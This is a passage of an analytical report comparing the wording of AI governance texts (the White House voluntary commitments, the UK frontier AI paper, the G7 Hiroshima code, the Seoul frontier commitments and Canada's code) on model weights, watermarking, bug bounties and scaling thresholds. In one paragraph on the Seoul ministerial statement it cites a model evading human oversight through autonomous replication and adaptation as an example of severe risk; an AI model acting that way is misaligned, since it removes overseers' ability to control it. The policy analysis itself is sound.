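| Post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse | No mention of misuse after deployment | "incidents and patterns of misuse, after deployment" |
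| Priority research and investment on societal, safety, and security risks | Research on "societal, environmental and safety risks", with investment | Research on "societal, safety and security risks", with investment |
| Data input controls and audit | No principle on data | "data input controls and audits" |

Any one of these changes could be a coincidence, but all three are much less likely to be. Britain belongs to the G7, so its officials were helping to negotiate the principles while they waited for the companies' answers. They probably took headings from one list to the other. Some wording may have gone the other way, because the ministers had already paired research with investment on 7 September, and Donelan may have sent the letter later that month.

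Under a heading it shares with the UK Government's paper, the G7 code has two sentences, which cover safeguards for personal data, copyrighted material and "other data which could result in harmful model capabilities", and the transparency of training data. The UK paper has several pages, which cover the same concerns and add others, such as biased data, misinformation and datasets that customers use to adapt a model. The two texts share a purpose but no complete sentence, so their drafters probably shared an outline and wrote the details separately. The UK Government acknowledged only that it meant its paper to "build on and complement" work in the G7 and elsewhere.

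The British published their heading unchanged in substance on 27 October. Three days later the G7 replaced "controls and audits" in Action 11 with "measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property" and removed the reference to harmful capabilities. A developer can therefore follow the action fully without checking whether its training data would teach a model how to make weapons. The action now begins with data quality and the need to avoid harmful biases. The ministers had said in September that they would return to intellectual property and data protection, and these became its main subjects.

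### Who claims the code

In May 2024 the US State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) said that the United States had "internationalized and expanded on the voluntary commitments" through a G7 process led by Japan. The code's text supports much of this account. It includes all eight commitments, lists the risks in the American order, and shares long passages with the American text that no other known source accounts for. "Expanded" is also fair, since the code adds three actions and two risks, although its promises are weaker.

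However, the text cannot show that American officials brought the wording into the code. The commitments were public, so a Japanese or British official could have copied them just as easily. The United States had also consulted the other six G7 countries about the commitments, so some of the shared wording may not have been purely American. The State Department's account may also be biased, because the department was describing its own success.

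The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) describes the principles as "jointly developed by the EU with the other G7 members". It traces the Commission's work on the code to the Luleå meeting and does not mention the White House commitments. The claim of joint development is hard to refute, because any text that all the members negotiated is in some sense joint.

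The code contains some European wording. The ministers' first two principles mention "placing on the market", the standard term in EU product law for making something available for sale, where the White House had written of "public releases". The code also describes certain uses of AI as "not acceptable", which recalls the AI Act's ban on systems with unacceptable risks. But little is left of what Vestager had proposed in May, when she named watermarking and external audits. Watermarking is in the code, but American companies had already promised it. The word "audit" disappeared with the October heading on data, and the closest term in the final text is "independent external testing".

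The G7 names the OECD's 2019 AI principles as the foundation of the code, and the wording supports this. The OECD wanted AI systems to be safe "throughout their entire lifecycle" so that they would not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", and wanted developers to ensure traceability "in relation to datasets, processes and decisions made during" that lifecycle. Action 1 follows almost the same sequence, from "throughout their entire lifecycle" and "unreasonable risks" to traceability "in relation to datasets, processes, and decisions made during system development". Action 9 calls for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy and human-centric AI", which slightly expands the title the OECD gave its principles.

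The OECD wording was already in the October draft and is mostly about values and general duties. The OECD principles do not explain the eleven headings or the list of risks, both of which are much closer to the White House text. The G7 leaders (2023) did not explain where these came from either. Their statement of 30 October credited the progress of their own ministers, including the September text.

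CSIS offers a broader account, in which the code "builds upon and aligns closely with existing policies in all G7 nations". The code does align with those policies, but this is weak evidence that it was derived from them. Most national AI policies of the time called for transparency and risk management, so the code would have resembled them even if its drafters had never read them.

The American account explains more of the text than any of the others, but it does not explain the OECD's language on safety and traceability, the European legal terms or the headings shared with the British request.

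### From actions to questions

On the day the code came out, the Commission said the first signatories would follow "in the near future". The G7 eventually used a questionnaire instead. Its governments had promised in the code to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms", and in March 2024 their ministers gave the task to the OECD. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft that summer, according to CAIDP, and G7 ministers discussed the findings in October. The OECD opened the final version on 7 February 2025.

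The questionnaire regroups the eleven actions into seven sections. For example, monitoring for vulnerabilities, which used to have its own heading, is now part of the questions on identifying and managing risks. One of the early questions is how an organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". The code used that phrase without defining it, as the OECD did in 2019, so each developer now has to supply its own definition.

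Turning the code's actions into questions made it easier for organisations to respond without breaking a commitment. Under the code, an organisation "should" publish reports on its significant new releases. In the questionnaire, it describes what it publishes, and a truthful answer that it publishes little is still complete. The British request had worked similarly, but the OECD's questions are standard and public, so readers can compare organisations more easily than they could from the letters to Donelan.

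Seventeen organisations published the first reports on 22 April 2025. Seven were Japanese companies, including NTT, Fujitsu and SoftBank. Of the seven companies that made the original promises to the White House, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, but Amazon, Inflection and Meta did not. Fayston Preparatory School also filed a report, since the code is open to academic bodies as well as companies. By March 2026 the OECD was testing a shorter second version of the questionnaire.

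## The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The British paper of October 2023 combined practices on scaling with six areas adapted from the American promises, but it did not ask companies to commit to any of them. The G7 adapted all eight promises for its Hiroshima code and left out scaling. In the Seoul commitments, companies accepted both the eight American headings and a version of the British scaling practices. One long sentence in the introduction lists the headings in shortened form, and most of paragraphs I to VIII develop the scaling practices. The two parts are largely unblended, and even their terms differ. Testing, for example, is "red-teaming" in the introduction and "evaluations" in paragraph I.

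### Eight headings in one sentence

In that sentence the companies "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices" and name eight practices in the same order as the White House list. The table compares the White House's published headings with AGORA's copy of the Seoul text.

| White House heading | What Seoul kept or changed | What Seoul cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Keeps "internal and external red-teaming"; adds "for severe and novel threats" | Misuse, societal risks and national security, "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas" |
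| 2. Information sharing | Keeps "work toward information sharing" | Who shares ("companies and governments") and what they share |
| 3. Security of model weights | Identical, all 14 words | Nothing |
| 4. Reports by outsiders | "Incent" becomes "incentivize" | Nothing |
| 5. Marking of AI-made content | First 16 words identical | "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" |
| 6. Public reporting | First 14 words identical | Societal risks, "such as effects on fairness and bias" |
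| 7. Research on societal risks | "AI systems" becomes "frontier AI models and systems" | Bias, discrimination and privacy |
| 8. Greatest challenges | "society's" becomes "the world's"; "systems" becomes "models and systems" | Nothing |

Whoever drafted the Seoul sentence almost certainly worked from the White House headings or from a document that reproduced them. The White House headings have 158 words and the Seoul versions 99, not counting the "to" in front of most of them. Of those 99, 83 appear in the same order in the matching White House heading. The eight items also come in the same order in both texts. Eight items can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and although some orders are more natural than others, the G7 covered the same eight subjects in a different order.

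The grammar supports this. The first practice is a noun phrase, "internal and external red-teaming", while the other seven begin with "to", as in "to invest in cybersecurity". Those seven would fit after "commit" but don't fit after "best practices ... including". In the White House list, the first heading begins "Commit to internal and external red-teaming", and the other seven begin with plain verbs such as "Invest". Deleting "Commit to" from the first heading and adding "to" before the rest would produce this mismatch.

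Although Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, the list can't have come from the headings in the British paper, which had reduced the eight commitments to six areas. The Seoul list has all eight and restores "societal" to the heading on research. The Hiroshima code is not the main source either, because it refers to "advanced AI systems' capabilities", while the White House and Seoul texts both have "model or system capabilities". The phrase "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" was in several documents by then, but in the Seoul text it comes after those American words, which suggests that it also came from the American list. The July and September versions of that list have the same headings, so the wording can't show which one the drafters used.

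### What the shorter list leaves out

Most of the cuts come at the end of a heading, where the White House had specified what the promise covered. The clause on information sharing was cut most. It now has four words and specifies neither a partner nor a subject, so a company could arguably satisfy it by sharing almost anything with almost anyone. Paragraph VII fills part of the gap by calling for companies to give their home governments and other "trusted actors" details they cannot publish. But no numbered paragraph calls for companies to warn one another about dangerous capabilities or new ways round safeguards, which was half of the original heading.

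The words "bias", "fairness", "discrimination" and "privacy" do not appear in the Seoul text. "Societal risks" appears in three of the White House headings but only once in the Seoul list, in the clause on research. The signatories therefore promised to study societal risks, but no longer to test for them or discuss them in public reports. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, one of the signatories, seems to have had a different impression. In the UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, he was pleased that Britain and the industry had increasingly focused on disinformation, bias and "keeping humans in the loop", none of which the commitments mention.

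The phrase "severe and novel threats" appears in neither the White House list nor the Hiroshima code. It fits the rest of the Seoul text, which is about "severe risks", so it probably originated there. It could mean threats that are both severe and novel, or threats that are either severe or novel. Email fraud, for example, is an old crime that AI may make much worse. A company would have to test for it only under the second reading, and only if the harm is severe enough.

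The drafters also took nothing from the explanatory paragraphs under the American headings, so the Seoul text omits the list of five risks for red-teaming and the 27 words on cyberattacks that the G7 had copied. It names no kind of attack or weapon. Governments named some the next day in a separate ministerial statement, summarised in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The statement covers help for "non-state actors" in the "development, production, acquisition or use" of chemical or biological weapons. The White House text listed the same activities, but with "design" in place of "production". "Production" may come from the two weapons treaties that the ministers cited, which both have the word in their titles. The ministers' other example was a model that evades human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation", the term used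 in the British paper of October 2023.

"Current best practices" is a generous description of the list. The White House had announced these items as new promises only ten months earlier, and the scores Wang and colleagues later gave companies suggest that many had published little evidence of following them.

### Spelling and phrase clues

Most of the text uses British spelling, with "organisations" throughout and "behaviours" in paragraph III, but the list of best practices has "incentivize" and "prioritize". The text does not follow any single standard, because British publishers that prefer "-ize" would also print "organizations".

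AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments uses the British spelling "organisations" but the American spellings "prioritize" and "incentivize". The phrase "prioritize research on societal risks posed by" matches the start of the White House heading word for word, so pasting is the obvious explanation for the spelling there. "Incentivize" cannot have come from that document, because the White House wrote "Incent". Both words appear in the G7 code, so American spelling alone does not show that the wording came from the White House. AGORA's copy is unofficial and reformatted, but reformatting is unlikely to have changed two words and left every "organisations" alone.

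The spelling "toward" is a slightly better clue. The White House and the Seoul drafters wrote "work toward", while the final Hiroshima code has "Work towards", the usual British form.

"The world's greatest challenges" suggests the opposite, because the phrase is in the Hiroshima code, while the White House had "society's greatest challenges". The Seoul drafters substituted "incentivize" and "the world's" in otherwise intact American headings, and both are in the G7 text. The drafters may well have consulted that text, but each change also has a simpler explanation. "Incent" is rare outside American business English, and many editors would replace it. "The world's" suits an agreement among companies from several countries better than "society's", which suits a list for one country. British officials also used "the world's greatest challenges" about climate change, health, food and energy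 in the UK government's release of 22 May, so it may simply have been their usual wording.

The rest of the clause follows the American heading. The Seoul text has "develop and deploy" and "to help address", where the G7 wrote "Prioritize the development of" and "to address". The Hiroshima code therefore supplied at most a couple of corrections to an American list. The UK government's release of 21 May describes the new commitments as building on the US commitments and the Hiroshima code, but the Seoul text mentions neither.

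### From the British practices to paragraphs I to V

The British paper of October 2023 listed seven practices under responsible capability scaling, an approach that began with Anthropic and METR. Paragraphs I to V of the Seoul text cover the first five in nearly the same order.

| Seoul paragraph | British practice | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks across the lifecycle | 1. Risk assessments and monitoring | Assessment before training becomes "as appropriate" |
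| II. Set thresholds for "intolerable" risk | 2. Risk thresholds | Companies must explain their thresholds and give examples |
| III. Explain how mitigations will keep risks within thresholds | 3 and 4. Specific mitigations for each threshold and stage | Companies need not name mitigations in advance |
| IV. Set out what happens at a threshold | 3 and 5. Residual risk assessment; preparing to pause | A promise not to develop or deploy "at all" in extreme cases |
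| V. Keep improving the methods | 2. Continual refinement of thresholds | Becomes a duty to invest, covering mitigations too |

The evidence here differs in kind from that for the list of best practices. The two documents share 16 consecutive words in their definitions of frontier AI, but paragraphs I to V share no long string of words with the British practices, only a sequence of steps and a group of terms. The British paper has "pre-specify", "breach" and "residual risk", and the Seoul text has "pre-defined", "breached" and "residual risks". Both documents also describe being within a threshold, which is less common than staying below one, the wording in paragraphs IV and V of the Seoul text. The UK Government warned that mitigations might not be enough to place a model "within a risk threshold", and in Seoul companies undertook to keep risks "within defined thresholds".

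The sequence proves little, because under any scaling policy a company has to assess a risk before deciding what to do about it. The drafters also had company policies to work from. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and in August 2024 METR counted three detailed policies with the elements of these paragraphs, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the British government issued the October paper and co-issued the Seoul text with South Korea, so the simplest explanation is that the Seoul text drew directly on the paper. Company policies may have supplied some of the details.

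Most of the British practices became weaker in the Seoul commitments. British officials had recommended assessing risks before developing a model, before deploying it, and "as appropriate" over the rest of its life. In paragraph I of the Seoul text, only the assessment before deployment is firm, and "as appropriate" applies to assessments before and during training. The British paper had explained that the earlier assessment matters because somebody could steal or leak a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release.

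The change in paragraph III is larger. The British wanted companies to commit in advance to specific mitigations at each threshold. A company might promise to offer its model only to vetted laboratories if it could help somebody make a virus. Under paragraph III, a company instead has to explain how it will identify suitable mitigations and put them in place. It could describe a committee that will choose them later, which gives an outsider much less to check.

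The Seoul definitions also replaced the British call for "specific, testable observations" with a vaguer sentence: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." They settled the disagreement between Anthropic's capability thresholds and the British risk thresholds by allowing companies to use capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the way they deploy the model, or a mixture. Companies that had already published policies therefore did not have to redesign them.

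The word "intolerable" is new. The British paper discussed how much risk to accept and suggested reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". Safety engineers who apply that test commonly treat some risks as intolerable whatever the benefit, so the word may come from the same tradition. It sets a lower standard than "acceptable" would. Suppose a company rates risks from 0 to 10 and considers anything up to 2 acceptable and anything from 8 intolerable. Paragraph II requires it to publish and explain the threshold of 8. A model rated 6 would not cross that threshold, even though its risk is well above what the company finds acceptable. The phrase "would be deemed intolerable" also does not specify who decides. Companies should define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including governments "as appropriate", but the companies make the final decision.

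### The promise to stop

The British had asked companies to "make preparations to pause" if a model reached a threshold before the agreed mitigations were ready. In paragraph IV, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations that keep the risks below the thresholds. This is the only sentence in the numbered paragraphs that uses "commit" as a verb. Elsewhere, companies "will" do some things and "should" do others. "Should" appears seven times in the numbered paragraphs, even though the document is a list of promises. The Hiroshima drafters had done the reverse by leaving the language of promises in a guidance document.

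The absolute promise in Seoul is stronger than the British wording, but it covers fewer situations. It applies only "in the extreme" and only where mitigations "cannot be applied". Suppose a test puts a model over a threshold, and engineers expect to take four months to build a safeguard that would bring the risk back down. The British practice covers this case, and the company would pause for the four months. The Seoul promise does not clearly apply, since the company can apply a mitigation, just not yet. Under the milder sentence that applies instead, the company should have processes for going ahead only if it assesses that residual risks "would stay below" the threshold. A cautious company would then stop, but another might continue training, confident that the safeguard would be ready before release.

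People who welcomed the promise described it differently. In the UK government's release, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety, welcomed commitments to halt models that present extreme risks "until they can make them safe". The next day, according to the UK government, Donelan spoke of thresholds beyond which companies "won't release their models", and did not mention development. The text covers both development and release, which matters because a company can still use an unreleased model internally or have it stolen.

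Some of the British practices are missing from the Seoul text. It does not commit companies to notifying governments when a model reaches a threshold or before they deploy it, only to sharing details "as appropriate". It also omits the British suggestions of reducing access to a model already in use and of releasing models on a small or reversible scale before a large or irreversible one.

The drafters also left out the British warning that nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. Several signatories had an interest in that omission. In the press release, Meta promoted its open-source Llama 3, and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi described itself as committed to open-sourcing its language models. It is unknown whether either organization asked for the omission.

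Paragraphs VI to VIII come mostly from the last two British practices, on sharing information and on accountability. They too are weaker than the originals in places. The British had recommended that outsiders verify whether a company followed its policy. Under paragraph VIII, a company explains how, "if at all", outsiders are involved, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

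### What Bletchley contributed

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 came between the two British texts. On the first day, Donelan chaired a roundtable on responsible capability scaling. The agenda, published in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), listed risk thresholds, risk assessments, "pre-commitments to specific risk mitigations" and accountability, all of which were also topics in the British paper of five days earlier. The meeting therefore passed existing ideas on to a wider group. It also added urgency, since companies had to put better policies in place "in months, not years", according to the chair's summary of the roundtable.

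The commitment to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, goes back partly to the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants welcomed the British paper as a "detailed precedent" and "pushed" all frontier developers to consider developing and publishing such policies. The Seoul text added a deadline and signatures, and it made the framework the means by which companies "demonstrate how they have achieved" the other commitments. The French summit took place in February 2025, so companies had about nine months.

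By December 2025, ten of the 16 original signatories had published policies, according to METR. The other six were IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

Another new term, "home governments", also has a likely forerunner at Bletchley. The British paper had referred to the "relevant government authority", meaning any national or international body with a mandate to receive the information. In paragraphs I, II and VII, the Seoul text refers instead to the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. On the second day at Bletchley, ten governments, the EU and a group of companies agreed on testing. In the UK government's statement of that agreement, *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised a growing role in outside evaluations of models "developed within their countries". Like the Seoul text, the statement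 ties a company to one government, although the two share no distinctive phrase.

The two texts can also tie a model to different governments. Google DeepMind is based in London, so Britain would be responsible under the Bletchley statement for a model developed there. But Google, which signed the Seoul commitments, has its headquarters in the United States, so its home government is the American government. The British government had helped to write a definition of home government that excluded it in the case of a Google model made in London, though the company could still choose to consult it as another trusted actor.

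The summit's main declaration contributed less. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments encouraged developers to provide "transparency and accountability on their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate" harmful capabilities. Accountability and transparency became the subjects of Outcomes 2 and 3 in Seoul, but both terms are common in texts about AI. The closest match is in the press release of 21 May, in which Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, promised "transparency and accountability on their plans to develop safe AI", repeating seven words of the declaration. His speechwriters evidently had the Bletchley text in mind, but the drafters of the commitments may not have.

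Participants at Bletchley had also left some more ambitious ideas for the summits in South Korea and France. Several wanted to give voluntary commitments a legal footing. Another suggestion was that governments might presume a model dangerous until proved safe, perhaps once it reached a certain level of capability. Paragraph IV slightly resembles this, because a company over its threshold may proceed only if it assesses the remaining risk as low enough. However, the company makes that assessment itself, and the commitments stayed voluntary. In The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024), Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it "problematic" that companies decide what is dangerous and then choose what to do about it.

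### How the text was agreed

The Guardian's reporter in Seoul wrote that the summit's main agreements were "all pieced together before it started", and thought the event useful mostly as a deadline and a stage. According to the same report, the British side treated the frontier commitments as its main announcement. The South Koreans also had a separate Seoul AI Business Pledge, which 14 companies signed, six of them Korean. The reporter guessed that the British focus on frontier AI had slightly disadvantaged Korean industry, which had only Samsung and Naver on the frontier list.

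Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the drafters also approached Chinese companies in the weeks or months before the summit, because they saw that an international agreement would need them. Only Zhipu.ai signed. Singer doubts that the others stayed away simply for lack of interest, but does not say what they objected to, if anything.

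Nine of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul had already accepted the American list. They are among the 15 that Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) names as having made the White House commitments by September 2023. One of the nine, Cohere, is Canadian. The other seven signatories were accepting the list for the first time. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* gives countries outside the United States for six of them: Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The seventh, xAI, is American. Mistral and xAI had already joined the testing session at Bletchley.

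Several features of the text would have made it easier for those six to sign, although this is an inference from the wording, not the companies' own explanation. The list has no American label, so a company from Abu Dhabi or Beijing was agreeing to "current best practices", not to promises made to President Biden. The drafters had cut "national security concerns" from the clause on red-teaming, and a foreign company could reasonably have asked whose security that meant. Under the numbered paragraphs, the only government a company is asked to consult or share details with is its own, so Zhipu.ai would consult Beijing, not London or Washington. The list had also lost so much detail that it contained little to oppose.

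The Hiroshima code had also given the American promises an international form. Inflection AI, which had made those promises, welcomed the code when it came out. Its statement, *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, praised the code for building on the promises and extending them beyond the United States. This argument would have been more useful to Mistral, whose home country belongs to the G7, than to companies in China, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates.

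The governments at the summit did not formally adopt the companies' text. In the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they "note" the frontier commitments, using about the weakest verb diplomats have for something they do not oppose. By contrast, they support putting the Hiroshima code into practice and "welcome" a statement on safety research.

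### Later texts in China, the European Union and California

In December 2024 DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments, which a think tank under China's industry ministry announced. Singer found their language similar and "sometimes identical" to that of the Seoul text, and concluded that the Seoul text had directly inspired them. Because the comparison relies on a translation from Chinese, exact word matches are weaker evidence of borrowing here than they are between English texts.

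Many of the parallels Singer describes are with the list of best practices: red-teaming, openness about capabilities and limitations, research on risks, and using frontier models to solve global challenges. All four were originally White House headings. The Seoul text is mainly about thresholds that companies must not cross, which Singer considers its main difference from the Chinese text, which goes further on data security and open-source models. If that is right, Chinese companies that had declined to sign in Seoul later accepted much of what came from Washington but much less of what came from London.

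Two texts of 2025, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53, cover the same subject as the numbered paragraphs of the Seoul commitments, and METR added both to the December 2025 edition of its comparison of company policies. The European code addresses "systemic risk", a term from the AI Act, and the Californian law addresses "catastrophic risk", while the Seoul text refers to "severe" risks that become "intolerable". Both call for developers of the most capable models to have a written framework for managing these risks, which is the main idea of the Seoul commitments. Neither appears to repeat the Seoul wording beyond stock terms such as "model weights". The shared idea is also only weak evidence that they derive from Seoul, because the drafters could have taken it directly from the companies' own policies.

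## Model weights, watermarks and bug bounties: three clauses followed through every text

Three of the White House commitments are easy to trace through the later texts because each concerns a specific practice: protecting model weights, marking AI-made content, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The table quotes the main wording of each.

| Text | Model weights | AI-made content | Flaws found by outsiders |
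|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | "safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" | "mechanisms that enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated" | "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" |
| British paper, October 2023 | "Security Controls Including Securing Model Weights" | "Research techniques that allow AI-generated content to be identified" | "Establish a vulnerability management process" |
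| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | "Invest in and implement robust security controls" | "reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms, where technically feasible" | "Identify and mitigate vulnerabilities" |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" | "mechanisms that enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated" | "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" |

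The first and last rows are almost the same, although two other texts came between them. The September version of the White House list changed none of the three clauses.

### Model weights

The heading of the White House clause commits companies only to "invest in" safeguards, but the paragraph beneath it adds definite precautions. One is a programme to detect insider threats, and the G7 copied its 20-word description exactly, including a comparison with how an organisation protects its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The comparison makes more sense in the White House text, where companies first promise to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", a promise the G7 dropped.

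Other precautions changed. American companies had to limit access to people "whose job function requires it", while the G7 asked only for "limited access" but added physical security, regular reviews and a process for managing vulnerabilities. The G7's sentence on secure storage also omits the word "unreleased". Read literally, it calls for developers to keep even published weights somewhere with limited access, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend. The full phrase "proprietary and unreleased model weights" still appears at the end of the action, in an example.

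The British paper shares almost no wording with the American clause. Officials wrote "insider risk" instead of "insider threat" and referred companies to guidance from Britain's own security agencies. They also covered topics that the other texts leave out, such as suppliers with poor security and the screening of contractors. Some attackers don't need the weights and instead send a model many queries, so the UK Government suggested logging what users enter.

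Even so, the British heading may have influenced the Hiroshima code. The heading combines "security controls" with "securing model weights". Both phrases appear in action 6 of the code, and neither is in the American list. They are ordinary terms, but the match is consistent with the other signs that British headings reached the G7 draft.

The Seoul text mentions model weights twice. Its introductory list repeats the whole American heading word for word. Paragraph III, in AGORA's copy, has "robust security controls for unreleased model weights", which takes its first three words from the G7's heading and its subject from the American one. The paragraph gives these controls only as one example of how a company might keep risks within its thresholds.

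A company that employs a large security team but lets every engineer copy an unreleased model to a laptop would break the American promise, provided the model was powerful enough to be in scope, and ignore the Hiroshima guidance. It would still meet the Seoul commitment, which requires only that a company invest in safeguards. In the American and Seoul texts, the duty covers only unreleased weights, so it ends once a company publishes them.

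### Marking AI-made content

The American watermarking promise covers audio and images but not text. The British and G7 versions dropped that limit, so they also cover text, which is harder to watermark. The UK Government outlined one method for text, in which a developer makes a model slightly more likely to choose certain words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a detector can find it if the passage is long enough.

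Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts because the pattern is statistical. Suppose a watermark makes a model choose from a favoured half of its vocabulary 60% of the time instead of 50%. A 20-word message would then have about 12 favoured words instead of 10, but roughly a quarter of unmarked messages would have at least 12 by chance. A 1,000-word text would have about 600 instead of 500, which would practically never happen by chance. But even in a long text, somebody could remove the watermark by having another model paraphrase it.

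Officials concluded that every method could be evaded and that none was certain to work on a large scale. They therefore suggested that companies "research" and "explore" these methods, whereas the American companies had promised to "develop and deploy" them.

The G7 kept "develop and deploy" in its heading but added "where technically feasible". Below the heading, a sentence about including an identifier of "the service or model that created the content" shares 16 consecutive words with the American paragraph. The G7 also replaced the specific American exemptions, such as the one for AI assistants' default voices, with "where appropriate and technically feasible".

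The G7's Hiroshima code weakened the promise to develop detection tools but specified that users should benefit from them. Under the White House commitments, companies "will" develop tools to check whether their systems made a piece of content, but the clause doesn't specify who may use them. Under the Hiroshima code, organisations "should also endeavor" to develop such tools, which should "allow users to determine" whether an organisation's system made the content. A company that kept its detector for its own investigators would satisfy the White House wording but not the G7's.

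The Seoul drafters returned to the American heading, which covers only audio and images, but cut the reference to watermarking and provenance. A company that makes only a text chatbot therefore has nothing to mark under either clause, though under the Hiroshima code it should mark its output if feasible. A company that makes images could arguably keep the Seoul promise with a visible caption that anyone can crop out, whereas the American companies promised "robust" mechanisms.

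The Seoul clause may also exclude dedicated image generators, which are among the most relevant products, because the Seoul commitments cover only frontier AI and define it as general-purpose. The White House had avoided this problem by naming an image generator, DALL-E 2, among its examples of the frontier.

### Rewards for reporting flaws

American companies had promised to offer bounties or similar rewards, but British officials doubted that the usual bug bounty suited AI models. A software company generally knows how to fix a reported fault, but an AI developer may not know how to stop a model from misbehaving. Publicising a flaw that nobody can fix may help attackers. It is also hard to specify in advance what counts as a flaw.

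The British instead suggested a process that could accept almost any kind of report, from ways round a model's safeguards to wrong answers from a healthcare chatbot. In their section on security, they added that researchers who report vulnerabilities should "receive legal safe harbour", meaning the company won't take legal action over their testing. The other three texts include no such protection.

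The G7 copied a 12-word American phrase about bounties, changing only "incent" to "incentivize", and surrounded it with qualifications. Organisations "are encouraged to consider, for example, facilitating" outside reports, "such as through" bounties or prizes. They can therefore consider the idea, reject it and still follow the code. The word "facilitating" also appears in the White House fact sheet (AGORA holds a copy), but it is too common to show whether the G7 drafters used the fact sheet as well as the full text.

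The code is stricter about what happens after a report arrives. Organisations should "take appropriate action" on vulnerabilities, whereas the American companies' promise does not require them to fix the vulnerabilities reported to them.

The Seoul list has the American heading, including the word "incentivize", but does not mention bounties. A company that gives outsiders an email address for reports and pays them nothing breaks the American promise. It can still follow the Hiroshima code and the British paper, which emphasises clear procedures over rewards. Whether it keeps the Seoul promise depends on what counts as an incentive, and public thanks might be enough.

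### Canada's code as a comparison

Canada launched a voluntary code for generative AI on 27 September 2023, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI* (2023). The code addresses many of the same topics as the White House commitments, which Washington had discussed with the Canadians. In August, The Logic's *Ottawa developing voluntary guardrails for safety, transparency in generative AI* noted that many of the American commitments resembled those Ottawa was considering. The Canadian text therefore helps show how much wording two governments would share just because they were writing about the same things.

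The table gives the longest run of words that each later text shares with the American heading or paragraph on the same subject. The Canadian figures are for the full text of the *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023) from ISED, Canada's industry department.

| Clause | Hiroshima heading | Hiroshima explanation | Seoul list | Canadian code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
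| Model weights | 5 | 20 | 14 | No such clause |
| AI-made content | 3 | 16 | 16 | 3 |
| Flaws found by outsiders | 1 | 7 | 8 | No such clause |

Canada's code has no clause on model weights or bug bounties, so only its watermarking clause can be compared with the American wording. Under that clause, developers of publicly available systems provide a "reliable and freely available method to detect" what their systems generate, with audio and images as the first priority. The two governments wanted similar things, but their clauses share no more than three words in a row, "content generated by". So the 16 words that the G7 shares with Washington were not the only natural way to describe the idea.

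The Canadians also worded a much vaguer promise differently. The White House wrote of addressing "society's greatest challenges", while the Canadian code has "the most pressing global challenges of our time".

Canada's code is closely related to the G7's Hiroshima code. Both use the same 19 words to call for policies, procedures and training so that staff know their duties and "the organization's risk management practices". The Canadian page has a modification date of 20 October 2023, ten days before the G7 published its code, so the wording was probably public in Canada first. In the G7 code it appears under action 5, on governance, which has no counterpart in the American list. The two codes also have shorter parallels in passages that the G7 did not take from Washington. Both include measures to "manage data quality" and limit bias, and both call for an assessment of cybersecurity risks.

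Canadian officials may well have contributed these passages to the G7 text. According to ISED's *What we heard*, the department designed its consultation on the code partly to support Canada's role in international talks on such codes. But Ottawa could also have taken the wording from an unpublished G7 draft. The Canadian code usually calls its subjects "firms", so "the organization's" is slightly out of place there. Both groups of drafters may also have taken the sentence from an older management standard. The Canadian code is therefore a useful comparison for the American wording, but it cannot be treated as independent of the G7's.

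### Verbs and addressees

The choice of verb depends partly on who is being addressed, since only someone who has agreed to a text can "commit" to it. Seven named companies had agreed to the White House list, so it could use "commit", "will", "agree" and "pledge". The British wrote for "a very small number of AI organisations" that had agreed to nothing, and mixed instructions with "could" and "may". In the Canadian code, signatories "commit to adopting" the measures and all firms "should" apply them, while in the press release organisations are only "encouraged to apply" them.

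The G7 addressed every organisation that develops advanced AI, and its verbs vary between actions. The eleven actions contain "should" 29 times and a form of "are encouraged to" eight times, and organisations "commit" to something four times. The choice of verb seems to reflect priorities, since organisations "should" have measures for storing weights securely but "are encouraged to consider" bounties.

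In Seoul, named companies again made the promises. They "affirm their commitment to implement" all eight items in the introductory list, so the same strong verb covers bug bounties and model weights. The wording is firmer than Hiroshima's, but the commitments are much less detailed.

### The definition of frontier AI

The Hiroshima code does not define the advanced systems it covers, and Canada's code covers generative AI with general-purpose capabilities, however powerful it is. The other texts cover only frontier models, but they define the frontier differently.

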